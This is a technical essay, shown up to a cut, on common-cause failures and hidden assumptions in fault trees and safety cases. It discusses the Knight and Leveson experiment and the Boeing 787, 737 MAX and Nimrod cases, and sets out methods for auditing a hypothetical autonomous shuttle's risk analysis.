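A developer can try to do better by making the teams work differently, for instance in different programming languages. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each way of working, A or B, now has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

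The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When A and B are the same, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. For the shuttle, θ_A and θ_B can stand for the miss rates of the camera and lidar detectors in each situation, as long as their misses are independent within a situation. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware whose failure probability varies with its environment.

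Suppose the camera detector has trouble only when the sun is low, and the lidar detector only with people in dark clothes, which reflect less of the laser light. Each situation makes up 1 per cent of demands, and the affected detector misses a tenth of the people in that situation. If the two situations never coincide, the detectors never miss the same person. The covariance is then −0.000001, which exactly cancels the product of the two failure probabilities.

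At most, a negative covariance can lower the probability of the shuttle's top event from 0.000002 to 0.000001, because the probability that both detectors miss cannot fall below zero. A positive covariance can add up to 0.000999. A small overlap between the situations that are hard for each detector is enough to lose the benefit. If a tenth of the low-sun situations also involve somebody in dark clothes, 1 demand in 1,000 is hard for both detectors. They then both miss on 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.00001, of demands. Including brake failures brings the total to 0.000011, which is over the limit.

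Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They also doubt claims of independence for systems that use different physical measurements, as the shuttle does. Different sensors are less likely to break down together, but the people who design the processing may still find the same situations difficult.

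### When nothing is known about dependence

The more the misses concentrate in the same few situations, the less the second detector helps. At worst, both miss everybody in the same 1 in 1,000 situations, so the probability that both miss is 0.001, the highest possible for an AND gate with these two inputs. An analyst who knows the two miss rates but not how the misses are related can therefore say only that the probability of both missing is between 0 and 0.001.

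| What the analyst assumes about the detectors | Lidar misses, given that the camera has missed | Both miss | Shuttle fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Beta factor of 5 per cent | 0.051 | 0.000051 | 0.000052 |
| Same hard situations, 1 per cent of demands | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Nothing | Up to 1 | Up to 0.001 | Up to 0.001 |

In every row, each detector misses 1 person in 1,000, but only the independent case meets the limit. The upper bound requires no assumption about dependence, though the two miss rates must still be right. However, it gives the developer no credit for the second detector.

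### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The upper bound may seem too pessimistic for components that different people have built separately. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

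Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a separate reference program that had already been through several million tests. The programs were individually very reliable; six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. They rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and the difference was far larger than that level requires.

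The dependence between programs varied greatly from pair to pair. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. The probability of both failing was as high as their individual failure rates allowed, even though the programs were written at different universities. Another pair failed together 15 times, when independence would predict 11. A developer who knew only the average dependence would have known little about either pair.

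Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or that compilers and tests may be better at catching mistakes that only one person makes.

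Redundancy still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, an improvement of more than a factor of 15. But the individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed at a rate of about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently, about 40 times lower than the actual rate. According to Littlewood and colleagues, some groups of three were also considerably less reliable than some single programs.

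The reply answered Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. The critics, as Knight and Leveson quote them, blamed the result on a casual development process and too little testing, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

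Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later explained that different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The developers of those programs had used a method close to the critics' own.

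Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence itself, because their critics offered no statistical test with a contrary result. The critics' broader point, that better development might reduce joint failures, remained open because nobody had compared development methods in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. Their programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. The subject has recently become practical again because large language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started to experiment with producing many versions, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

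Neither the experiment nor the models can supply the degree of dependence for a new system, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure it. For the shuttle, this means running both detectors on the same demands and counting how often both miss. To show with 95 per cent confidence that both miss on fewer than 9 in a million demands, the developer would need about 330,000 representative demands without a joint miss. This might be feasible for a shuttle fleet, but some aircraft software has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to accept it without one.

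## How assumptions fail to reach regulators and operators

The shuttle's analyst may know that nobody has run the two detectors on the same demands, but the regulator who approves the shuttle and the company that operates it know this only if somebody tells them. The analyst's information usually passes through several documents before it reaches them, and each document's author leaves something out.

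### From the worksheet to the depot

The analyst's worksheet records that the brake's figure depends on a daily test, but the analyst copies only the result, 1 in a million, into the fault tree. The summary of the analysis gives one figure for the whole shuttle, 2 in a million, and the safety case claims only that this figure is below 1 in 100,000. The regulator approves the shuttle on that basis, and the operator receives the approval and a maintenance manual. If the manual omits the test interval, the depot may well switch to monthly tests, which would make the claim false even though nobody had broken a written instruction.

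Very different assumptions can produce the same headline number, so readers can't tell from the number alone which ones were used. A total of 2 in a million could also describe a shuttle whose brakes never fail and whose detectors miss together on 2 demands in a million. Daily brake tests would not make that shuttle safer, but the shuttle in the fault tree depends on them.

Sometimes the developer never learns the assumption. The supplier of the camera detector might promise a miss rate of 0.001 but refuse to release its test images because competitors could learn from them. Even if the developer disclosed everything it knew, readers of the safety case would not learn whether the images included rain. A regulator may be able to inspect the images in confidence, but an operator usually cannot.

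An assumption can also become false after the analyst makes it. Suppose the developer raises the shuttle's top speed from 20 to 30 km/h after the analysis. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it becomes 2.25 times as long. The detectors now have to find people from further away, where they probably miss more than 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who compared the fault tree with the new shuttle would not notice this, because the parts and their connections are the same. The same problem can arise when a developer reuses an old analysis for a new vehicle. An engineer who remembers the original conditions might notice it, but in the cases Wilson and colleagues describe, that engineer had left.

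### A published analysis that reviewers could not follow

Publishing the whole analysis does not always help. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk from American nuclear power plants. The study combined fault trees with event trees, which trace an accident forwards from an initial failure. The Commission later asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

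The Lewis group reported in 1978 that the calculations were very difficult to follow through the Reactor Safety Study, which made the study less useful and harder for other experts to review. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that the analysts had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also criticised the executive summary as a poor description of the study that had lent itself to misuse in the public debate about reactors.

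Nobody had withheld the analysis, but an assumption is still undisclosed if an expert reader cannot find it. The group did not blame the method and wanted the Commission to use fault trees and event trees more. In January 1979 the Commission accepted the criticism and withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary.

### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston. The smoke came from the lithium-ion battery of the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the probable cause as a short circuit inside one cell, which made that cell overheat uncontrollably and set off the neighbouring cells. No passengers were on board, and one firefighter had minor injuries.

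Boeing's safety assessment had considered such a short circuit, but assumed that the affected cell would vent without harming the other cells or causing a fire. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014), Boeing gave no engineering rationale for this assumption and did not consider what would happen if it was wrong.

In a fault tree with "battery fire" as the top event, the assumption would remove internal short circuits from the tree. The calculated probability of a fire would then stay the same however often cells short-circuited.

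According to a comment in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post on a system safety mailing list, the assumption came from a single test in which a nail pierced a cell. If that is right, the evidence was very weak, because even if half of all short circuits spread to other cells, one test would miss the problem half the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent spread, Boeing would have needed about 59 tests in which none did, and the tests would have had to reproduce a real short circuit well.

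Boeing also underestimated how often the battery would fail. It predicted one failure in 10 million flight hours, but there were two within the first 100,000, according to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*. The second was on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan nine days after the Boston fire. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more failures in 100,000 hours is about 1 in 20,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The mailing-list post also mentions debris and badly wound cells that the manufacturer had no effective way of detecting. A failure rate for correctly made cells would not have covered these defects.

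The NTSB's finding, as FlightGlobal quotes it, faults both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, which failed to identify the design deficiency during certification. The assumption was in the assessment, so the FAA could have asked for the reasons behind it. Boeing responded mainly by redesigning the battery, adding insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013.

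### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

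The most important assumptions were in Boeing's functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways a function can fail and rate how serious each failure would be. The rating determines how reliable the system has to be, and so what failure probability any fault tree has to show. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

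The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traces this rating to assumptions about the pilots. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately use the trim controls, which move the stabiliser, to relieve the force on the control column, and would follow the procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were already known, were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and were used by Boeing for all its models.

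Boeing's engineers also had to assume how quickly the pilots would respond. They used four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react, which came from FAA guidance for test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found no studies to support this figure. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), also points out that test pilots know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots on routine flights.

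### A change after the first assessment

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over 1 degree in four seconds. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing's original analysis limited each activation to 0.6 degrees, but that Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The flight recorder data are consistent with the higher limit. They show automatic movements lasting nine or ten seconds, and at 0.27 degrees per second the stabiliser takes about nine seconds to move 2.5 degrees.

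| Pilots respond after | Movement with a limit of 0.6 degrees | Movement with a limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54 degrees | 0.54 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

With the lower limit, the stabiliser would stop after about two seconds however slowly the pilots responded, whereas with the higher limit a slow response could lead to four times as much movement. This made the assumed response time more important, although it was still four seconds.

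Boeing raised the limit because it had extended MCAS to low speeds. It did not revise the system safety assessment because it considered high speed the critical case, since the same stabiliser movement has more effect there. NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the change and kept the same rating. However, JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software after revision C. Revision C contained only the high-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.

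Boeing also assumed that the crew would fully correct each unwanted activation before the next, and so concluded that several would be no worse than one. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming. If a crew reversed only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, five activations would leave the stabiliser as far out of position as one uncorrected activation. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations.

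The simulator tests could not show how a sensor failure would affect the pilots' response. To simulate an unwanted activation, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without reproducing the false sensor reading that might cause it. The test pilots therefore did not experience the other effects of such a reading, including a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. All of these occurred on the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before them, and the NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

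The sensor received little attention because Boeing had not changed it. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the FAA's rules require an assessment of the changes and the areas they affect. MCAS relied on the sensor's readings but did not affect the sensor. Boeing also reused its assumption about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. JATR concluded that adding MCAS had invalidated this assumption under certain conditions, and that Boeing had not formally validated it for the new aircraft.

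Another assumption directly affected a calculated probability. Boeing had to show that an MCAS failure rated "hazardous" had a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. It multiplied the probability of the system failure by 10⁻³, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly). This is the calculation for an AND gate, and it means that a system failure probability of 10⁻⁴ is enough to meet the requirement. JATR considered this a non-standard use of a figure that the FAA had intended for choosing flight tests. A reader who saw only that the result met the requirement would not have known that a factor of 1,000 came from this assumption.

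### What Boeing told the FAA and the pilots

Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of the functional hazard assessment. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in internal documents called coordination sheets. The FAA received the information too late to influence the design of MCAS. Boeing also did not update its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Many of the documents it submitted were revised from those for the 737 NG, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. JATR concluded that FAA staff could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used, how far it could move the stabiliser, or other key details.

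The FAA also delegated much of the review to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff to review, but later delegated these too. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45. JATR believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, although the staffing figures do not show that a larger office would have found the problem.

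Some omissions were deliberate. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2013 meeting of Boeing employees who worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to keep the name internally, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim", an existing system that also moves the stabiliser. The description was technically correct, which made it harder to object to.

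Boeing also had evidence that a slow response could be dangerous. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing referred to this repeatedly in internal documents but never told the FAA, its customers or the airlines' pilots, and was not specifically required to. The test would have given the FAA a good reason to question the four-second assumption, although one test does not show how often pilots respond that slowly.

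Pilots received even less information. Boeing's safety argument depended on their response to MCAS, but their manual did not describe the system. In March 2016, the month it decided to revise MCAS for low speeds, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside the normal operating envelope. The FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge what training it required.

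In a letter to the committee in September 2020, Boeing denied hiding MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system, by name, and had described it as new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had given the FAA such information, and JATR also found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But a regulator or customer can know that a system exists without knowing how far it can move the stabiliser or how quickly pilots have to respond.

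At a hearing in 2019, Boeing's chief executive defended the omission of MCAS from the manual, arguing that pilots should get only the information they need to fly the aircraft. Another Boeing executive acknowledged that pilots wanted more information and promised to add it. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

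The 737 MAX therefore involved several kinds of non-disclosure. Some assumptions were in internal documents that the FAA did not receive, and Boeing kept the 2012 simulator result to itself. Apparently nobody had noticed how the assumed response time, the higher limit and the extra warnings would combine.

### The RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes for the Ministry of Defence. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that leaking fuel had most probably caught fire on a hot air duct.

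The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified this danger. BAE Systems had done most of the work, the ministry's Nimrod project team had managed it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise whose conclusion was more or less settled in advance. An assumption like this affects how hard people look for hazards and how readily they accept a low probability, but it does not belong to any particular basic event.

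The aircraft's record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The RAF had added another hot air duct in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave considered both changes, and the original 1969 duct, to be design flaws that contributed to the accident. Much of the 30-year record therefore came from aircraft without the combination of equipment that caught fire. The Therac-25's manufacturer had likewise relied on the record of an earlier machine with different protection.

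The central document was a hazard log, a list in which engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, rather than one large fault tree. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". These included the fire hazard from the duct. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how much work was unfinished and gave the impression that it was complete. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly. The ministry's project team later classed the fire hazard as tolerable.

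People had stopped noticing their shared assumption that the aircraft was safe, while BAE Systems knew about the unfinished entries and withheld their extent. The two problems reinforced each other, because a customer who already believes an aircraft is safe has little reason to ask how many hazards are still open. The Ministry of Defence both operated the Nimrod and approved it for flight, so no outside regulator reviewed the safety case. BAE Systems defended its work during the review, but Haddon-Cave rejected its account. The government accepted responsibility for the ministry's failings and apologised to the families.

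## How to audit a fault tree for unstated assumptions

The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case supported it without checking the work properly. To check a fault tree, a reviewer needs more than the safety case. The tree itself, the analyst's worksheet and the test reports behind the values are essential, and some time with the analyst helps. An outsider who has these can proceed in six steps:

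1. Recompute the probability of the top event.
2. Trace each value to its source.
3. List the events that the tree treats as independent, and ask for the evidence.
4. Vary the assumptions to find out which ones could make the claim false.
5. Look for failures that the tree leaves out.
6. Compare the prediction with operating experience.

### Recomputing the result and tracing the values

Recomputing the shuttle's total takes a minute because the tree has only two cut sets. It is worth doing because the reviewer has to compare each gate with the design. If the software brakes only when both detectors agree, the gate is wrong even though the developer's arithmetic is correct.

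Software for analysing large trees usually saves time by discarding cut sets below a chosen cutoff probability. Suppose a tree contains three redundant parts that each fail with a probability of 0.0001. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 10⁻¹², which is low enough for many cutoffs to remove the cut set. But if 5 per cent of each part's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the true probability is about 0.000005, half the limit in the shuttle's claim. A reviewer who works only from the printed list of cut sets will not see these parts, so it is better to ask for the cutoff and rerun the model with a lower one.

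The reviewer then asks for the document behind each value. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) sort the flaws of quantitative risk assessments into levels, the lowest being gaps in the record. An assessment might give no source for its data, cite an unobtainable source, or fail to identify the version of the system it describes. These flaws come first because nobody can recognise deeper errors until the record is complete. Rae and colleagues call their scheme a hypothesis still to be evaluated, but its tables make a useful checklist. One entry is results that look contrived, for instance because they exactly meet an external target. If the brake figure is exactly what the shuttle's claim requires, the reviewer should ask whether the analyst knew the required figure beforehand.

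After finding the source of a value, an auditor also needs to check how much data supports it. One miss in 1,000 test demands and 1,000 misses in a million both give the camera detector an estimated miss rate of 0.001, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about 0.0047 for the smaller test and about 0.00105 for the larger. If both detectors had a true miss rate of 0.0047, they would both miss on about 22 demands in a million even if they failed independently, which is more than twice the claimed limit. Both rates are unlikely to be that high, but a reader of the safety case could not consider the possibility without knowing the size of the tests.

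### Independence claims

Independence claims are easier to find in the list of cut sets than in the diagram, because events from distant branches can end up in the same cut set. Every cut set with two or more events contains such a claim, unless the analyst has modelled the dependence. The shuttle's tree has one such claim. Adding the remote supervisor would create a cut set of three events, with three pairs to check. A cut set of ten events has 45 pairs.

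For each pair, the reviewer asks what the two parts share and how the developer knows that they fail independently. Besides the weather and the roof panel, the shuttle's detectors may share the staff who labelled their training data. As evidence, the reviewer asks for a count of the demands that both detectors missed.

Analysts also multiply probabilities before entering them in the tree. Boeing's factor of 10⁻³ for the 737 MAX's position in its flight envelope had the same effect as an AND gate, but a reviewer who checked only the gates could have missed it. Every factor below 1 used to calculate a basic event's probability is therefore worth asking about.

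### Importance measures

Analysts rank basic events with importance measures, which show how strongly each event affects the result. Let P be the calculated probability of the top event. The analyst recalculates it once with event i certain to happen, which gives P(i = 1), and once with event i impossible, which gives P(i = 0). Three common measures are:

Birnbaum importance = P(i = 1) − P(i = 0)

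Fussell-Vesely importance = (P − P(i = 0)) / P

Risk achievement worth = P(i = 1) / P

Birnbaum importance is the rate at which P rises as event i becomes more likely. In the rare event approximation, Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of P that comes from cut sets containing event i. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which P would rise if event i were certain.

If the camera detector always missed, the shuttle would fail to stop whenever the lidar detector missed or the brake failed, or on 0.001001 of demands. If the camera detector never missed, the shuttle would fail to stop only when the brake failed, or on 0.000001 of demands. With P at 0.000002, the three measures are as follows.

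| Basic event | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector misses | 0.001 | 0.5 | About 500 |
| Lidar detector misses | 0.001 | 0.5 | About 500 |
| Brake fails | About 1 | 0.5 | About 500,000 |

The Fussell-Vesely values add up to 1.5 because the two detectors share a cut set. All three events are equally important by this measure. The brake has by far the highest risk achievement worth, because nothing can stop the shuttle if the brake fails. American nuclear analysts commonly treat an event as significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2, and all three events qualify easily.

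Comparing an event's Fussell-Vesely importance with its risk achievement worth helps to catch probabilities that are far too low. Suppose the shuttle's analyst had added "software loses the stop command" with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, the figure the Therac-25's manufacturer gave one of its computer events. The event's Fussell-Vesely importance would be 0.000005, but its risk achievement worth would be 500,000, because that measure hardly depends on the probability the analyst entered. An event with a tiny contribution and a very large risk achievement worth adds little risk only if its probability is right, so the source of that probability deserves a careful check.

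However, none of these measures shows that the detectors might miss the same people. To calculate the camera detector's risk achievement worth, the software sets its miss probability to 1 and leaves the lidar detector's at 0.001. On the road, a camera miss may be due to heavy rain, which also makes the lidar detector perform worse. The table also has no row for a shared cause that is missing from the tree. If the analyst adds a shared cause to the tree, using a beta factor of 5 per cent, its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.96 and the brake's falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. A developer who trusted the original ranking might have spent the safety budget on a better brake.

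A reviewer can partly get around this by setting both detectors' miss probabilities to 1 together. P then rises to 1, as it does when the brake fails. This shows how serious a shared cause would be, but not how often one occurs.

### Break-even values

The calculation that gave a break-even value of nine days for the brake tests works for any assumption. For the beta factor, the reviewer sets the shuttle's total equal to the claimed limit:

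0.001β + (0.001 × (1 − β))² + 0.000001 = 0.00001

The solution is a β of about 0.008, so the claim holds only if the beta factor is below that value. Each of the other assumptions also has a break-even value, found by varying that assumption while keeping the rest as they are in the tree.

| Assumption | Value in the tree | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor for the detectors | 0 | 0.8 per cent |
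| Camera detector's miss rate | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Both detectors' miss rates, raised together | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Brake's failure probability | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |
| Interval between brake tests | 1 day | 9 days |
| Total probability of failures missing from the tree | 0 | 0.000008 |

The reviewer then has to judge whether the true value could plausibly be past the point where the claim fails. If the developer has tested a camera detector thoroughly, it is unlikely to be nine times worse than stated. But a beta factor above 0.8 per cent is to be expected, since even the best score on the IEC 61508 checklist gives a value of 1 per cent for sensors. The reviewer can reach this judgement even if the developer cannot say whether the beta factor is 2 or 15 per cent, because the claim is false at both values.

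Testing assumptions one at a time can miss their combined effect. The shuttle fails to stop on about 8 demands in a million if only the brake test interval changes, from daily to weekly, and on about 5 if only the beta factor changes, to 0.3 per cent. Both results meet the limit, but the two changes together raise the figure to about 11 in a million, which exceeds it. Changing from daily to weekly tests also lowers the break-even beta factor from 0.8 to 0.2 per cent, so a safety case that gives one break-even value should also give the values of the other assumptions behind it.

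### Key assumptions in nuclear risk assessment

A reactor risk assessment can contain thousands of assumptions, too many to examine equally closely. NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments, first published in 2009, describes how to narrow them down. It distinguishes between uncertainty about parameter values, model choice, and completeness. For model uncertainty, the analyst lists the sources and the assumptions made in response, then drops those irrelevant to the decision. The analyst then replaces each remaining assumption with a reasonable alternative and compares the new result with the acceptance limit. An assumption is key if the alternative could change the decision.

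The independence of the detectors is a key assumption for the shuttle, because assuming a beta factor of a few per cent instead is also reasonable and reverses the conclusion. The assumption that the brake is tested daily matters just as much, but it concerns maintenance rather than a scientific dispute, so the developer can settle it by telling the operator to test the brake every day.

The nuclear guidance defines a reasonable alternative as one that has broad acceptance among specialists and a technical basis at least as sound as that of the original assumption. This keeps reviewers from wasting time on far-fetched possibilities, but it could also leave an assumption unchallenged because a whole industry shares it. Boeing's assumption of a four-second pilot response was consistent with the regulator's guidance, and a search for accepted alternatives might well have found none. A break-even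 calculation avoids this problem because the reviewer can work out the response time at which the aircraft becomes unsafe without first finding a specialist who considers that time realistic.

NUREG-1855 also warns about values that come from the same data. If one engineer guessed both detectors' miss rates, an error in the guess probably affects both. If q is the uncertain miss rate that the detectors share, multiplying the two averages understates the chance that both miss, because it leaves out the variance of q, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Suppose q has an average of 0.001 and a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution that analysts often use for failure rates, with a 95th percentile ten times its median. The average of q² is then about seven times the square of q's average, and the shuttle's total rises from 2 to about 8 in a million. This error occurs even if the detectors'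 misses are independent on the road, because both estimates rest on the same evidence.

### Looking for what is missing

The reviewer can look for events that the analyst left out by following one emergency stop from the moment somebody steps into the road until the shuttle is stationary. Calculations with the existing events cannot reveal these omissions. During the stop, the detectors process the scene, software passes a stop command to the brake, the brake grips the wheels and the tyres grip the road. The shuttle's tree covers the detectors and the brake, but leaves out lost commands and icy roads. According to the break-even table, all such omissions together may add no more than 8 in a million. Rae and colleagues list omissions to look for, including natural disasters, human and software errors, organisational failures, and phases such as start-up and maintenance.

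Many reviewers organise this search around defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, or the step that supports it, might be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use them in templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, written for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a record of the shuttle failing to stop three times in 100,000 demands. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false. If the developer measured both miss rates only in daylight, the shuttle might still meet its limit at night, but the tests would provide no evidence that it does.

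One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. The developer then has to answer each defeater with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. In the templates, these answers become part of the argument, so later readers can see each objection and how the developer dealt with it.

The answers vary in quality, so a reviewer should check that each one removes the doubt. For the defeater that failures of machine learning are hard to quantify, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest consulting specialists, assuming the worst case if necessary, or starting with a limited deployment to gain experience. A specialist cannot replace missing data. In the worst case, the shuttle's detectors could both miss on up to 1 demand in 1,000, a hundred times the limit. A limited deployment would provide data on joint misses, but passengers and pedestrians would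 bear the risk in the meantime unless a safety driver was on board.

### One doubt in several branches

A safety case argument can have common-cause failures of its own. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a developer who discovered after issuing a safety case that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, in many branches of the argument. The usual tree diagram cannot link these items of evidence.

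Their method starts with two numbers for each item, the confidence that the evidence is correct and the strength of its support for the claim. In one example, a formal proof and a set of tests independently support the claim that an algorithm is correct. The engineers have 50 per cent confidence in the proof, which would fully support the claim if correct. They have 90 per cent confidence in the test results, but these provide only 17 per cent support. The combined confidence, if there are no other grounds for the claim, is

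1 − (1 − 0.5 × 1) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) ≈ 0.58

Raising confidence in the proof to 90 per cent would increase the total to about 0.92. Complete certainty about the test results would increase it only to about 0.59, so the developer should have somebody check the proof.

Hobbs and colleagues extend this ordinary sensitivity analysis with information on who produced each item of evidence, who approved it and when, and which equipment they used. A program searches for suspicious patterns and lowers the confidence in everything that involves the suspect person or instrument. They tried this on a train control system's safety case, which had 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. One reviewer had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting all her approvals reduced confidence in the main claim by 67.68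 per cent.

That figure is more precise than the method allows. Hobbs and colleagues criticise tools that turn rough estimates into long decimals, and say that their own confidence values are only starting points. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument and found a case for each in which the result was implausible. The useful finding is that so much of the argument depends on one person's approvals, and showing this does not require a precise figure. For the shuttle, a similar search might show that the same people labelled the test images for both detectors. If they overlooked pedestrians in dark clothes, both measured miss rates would be too low.

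### Comparing the prediction with experience

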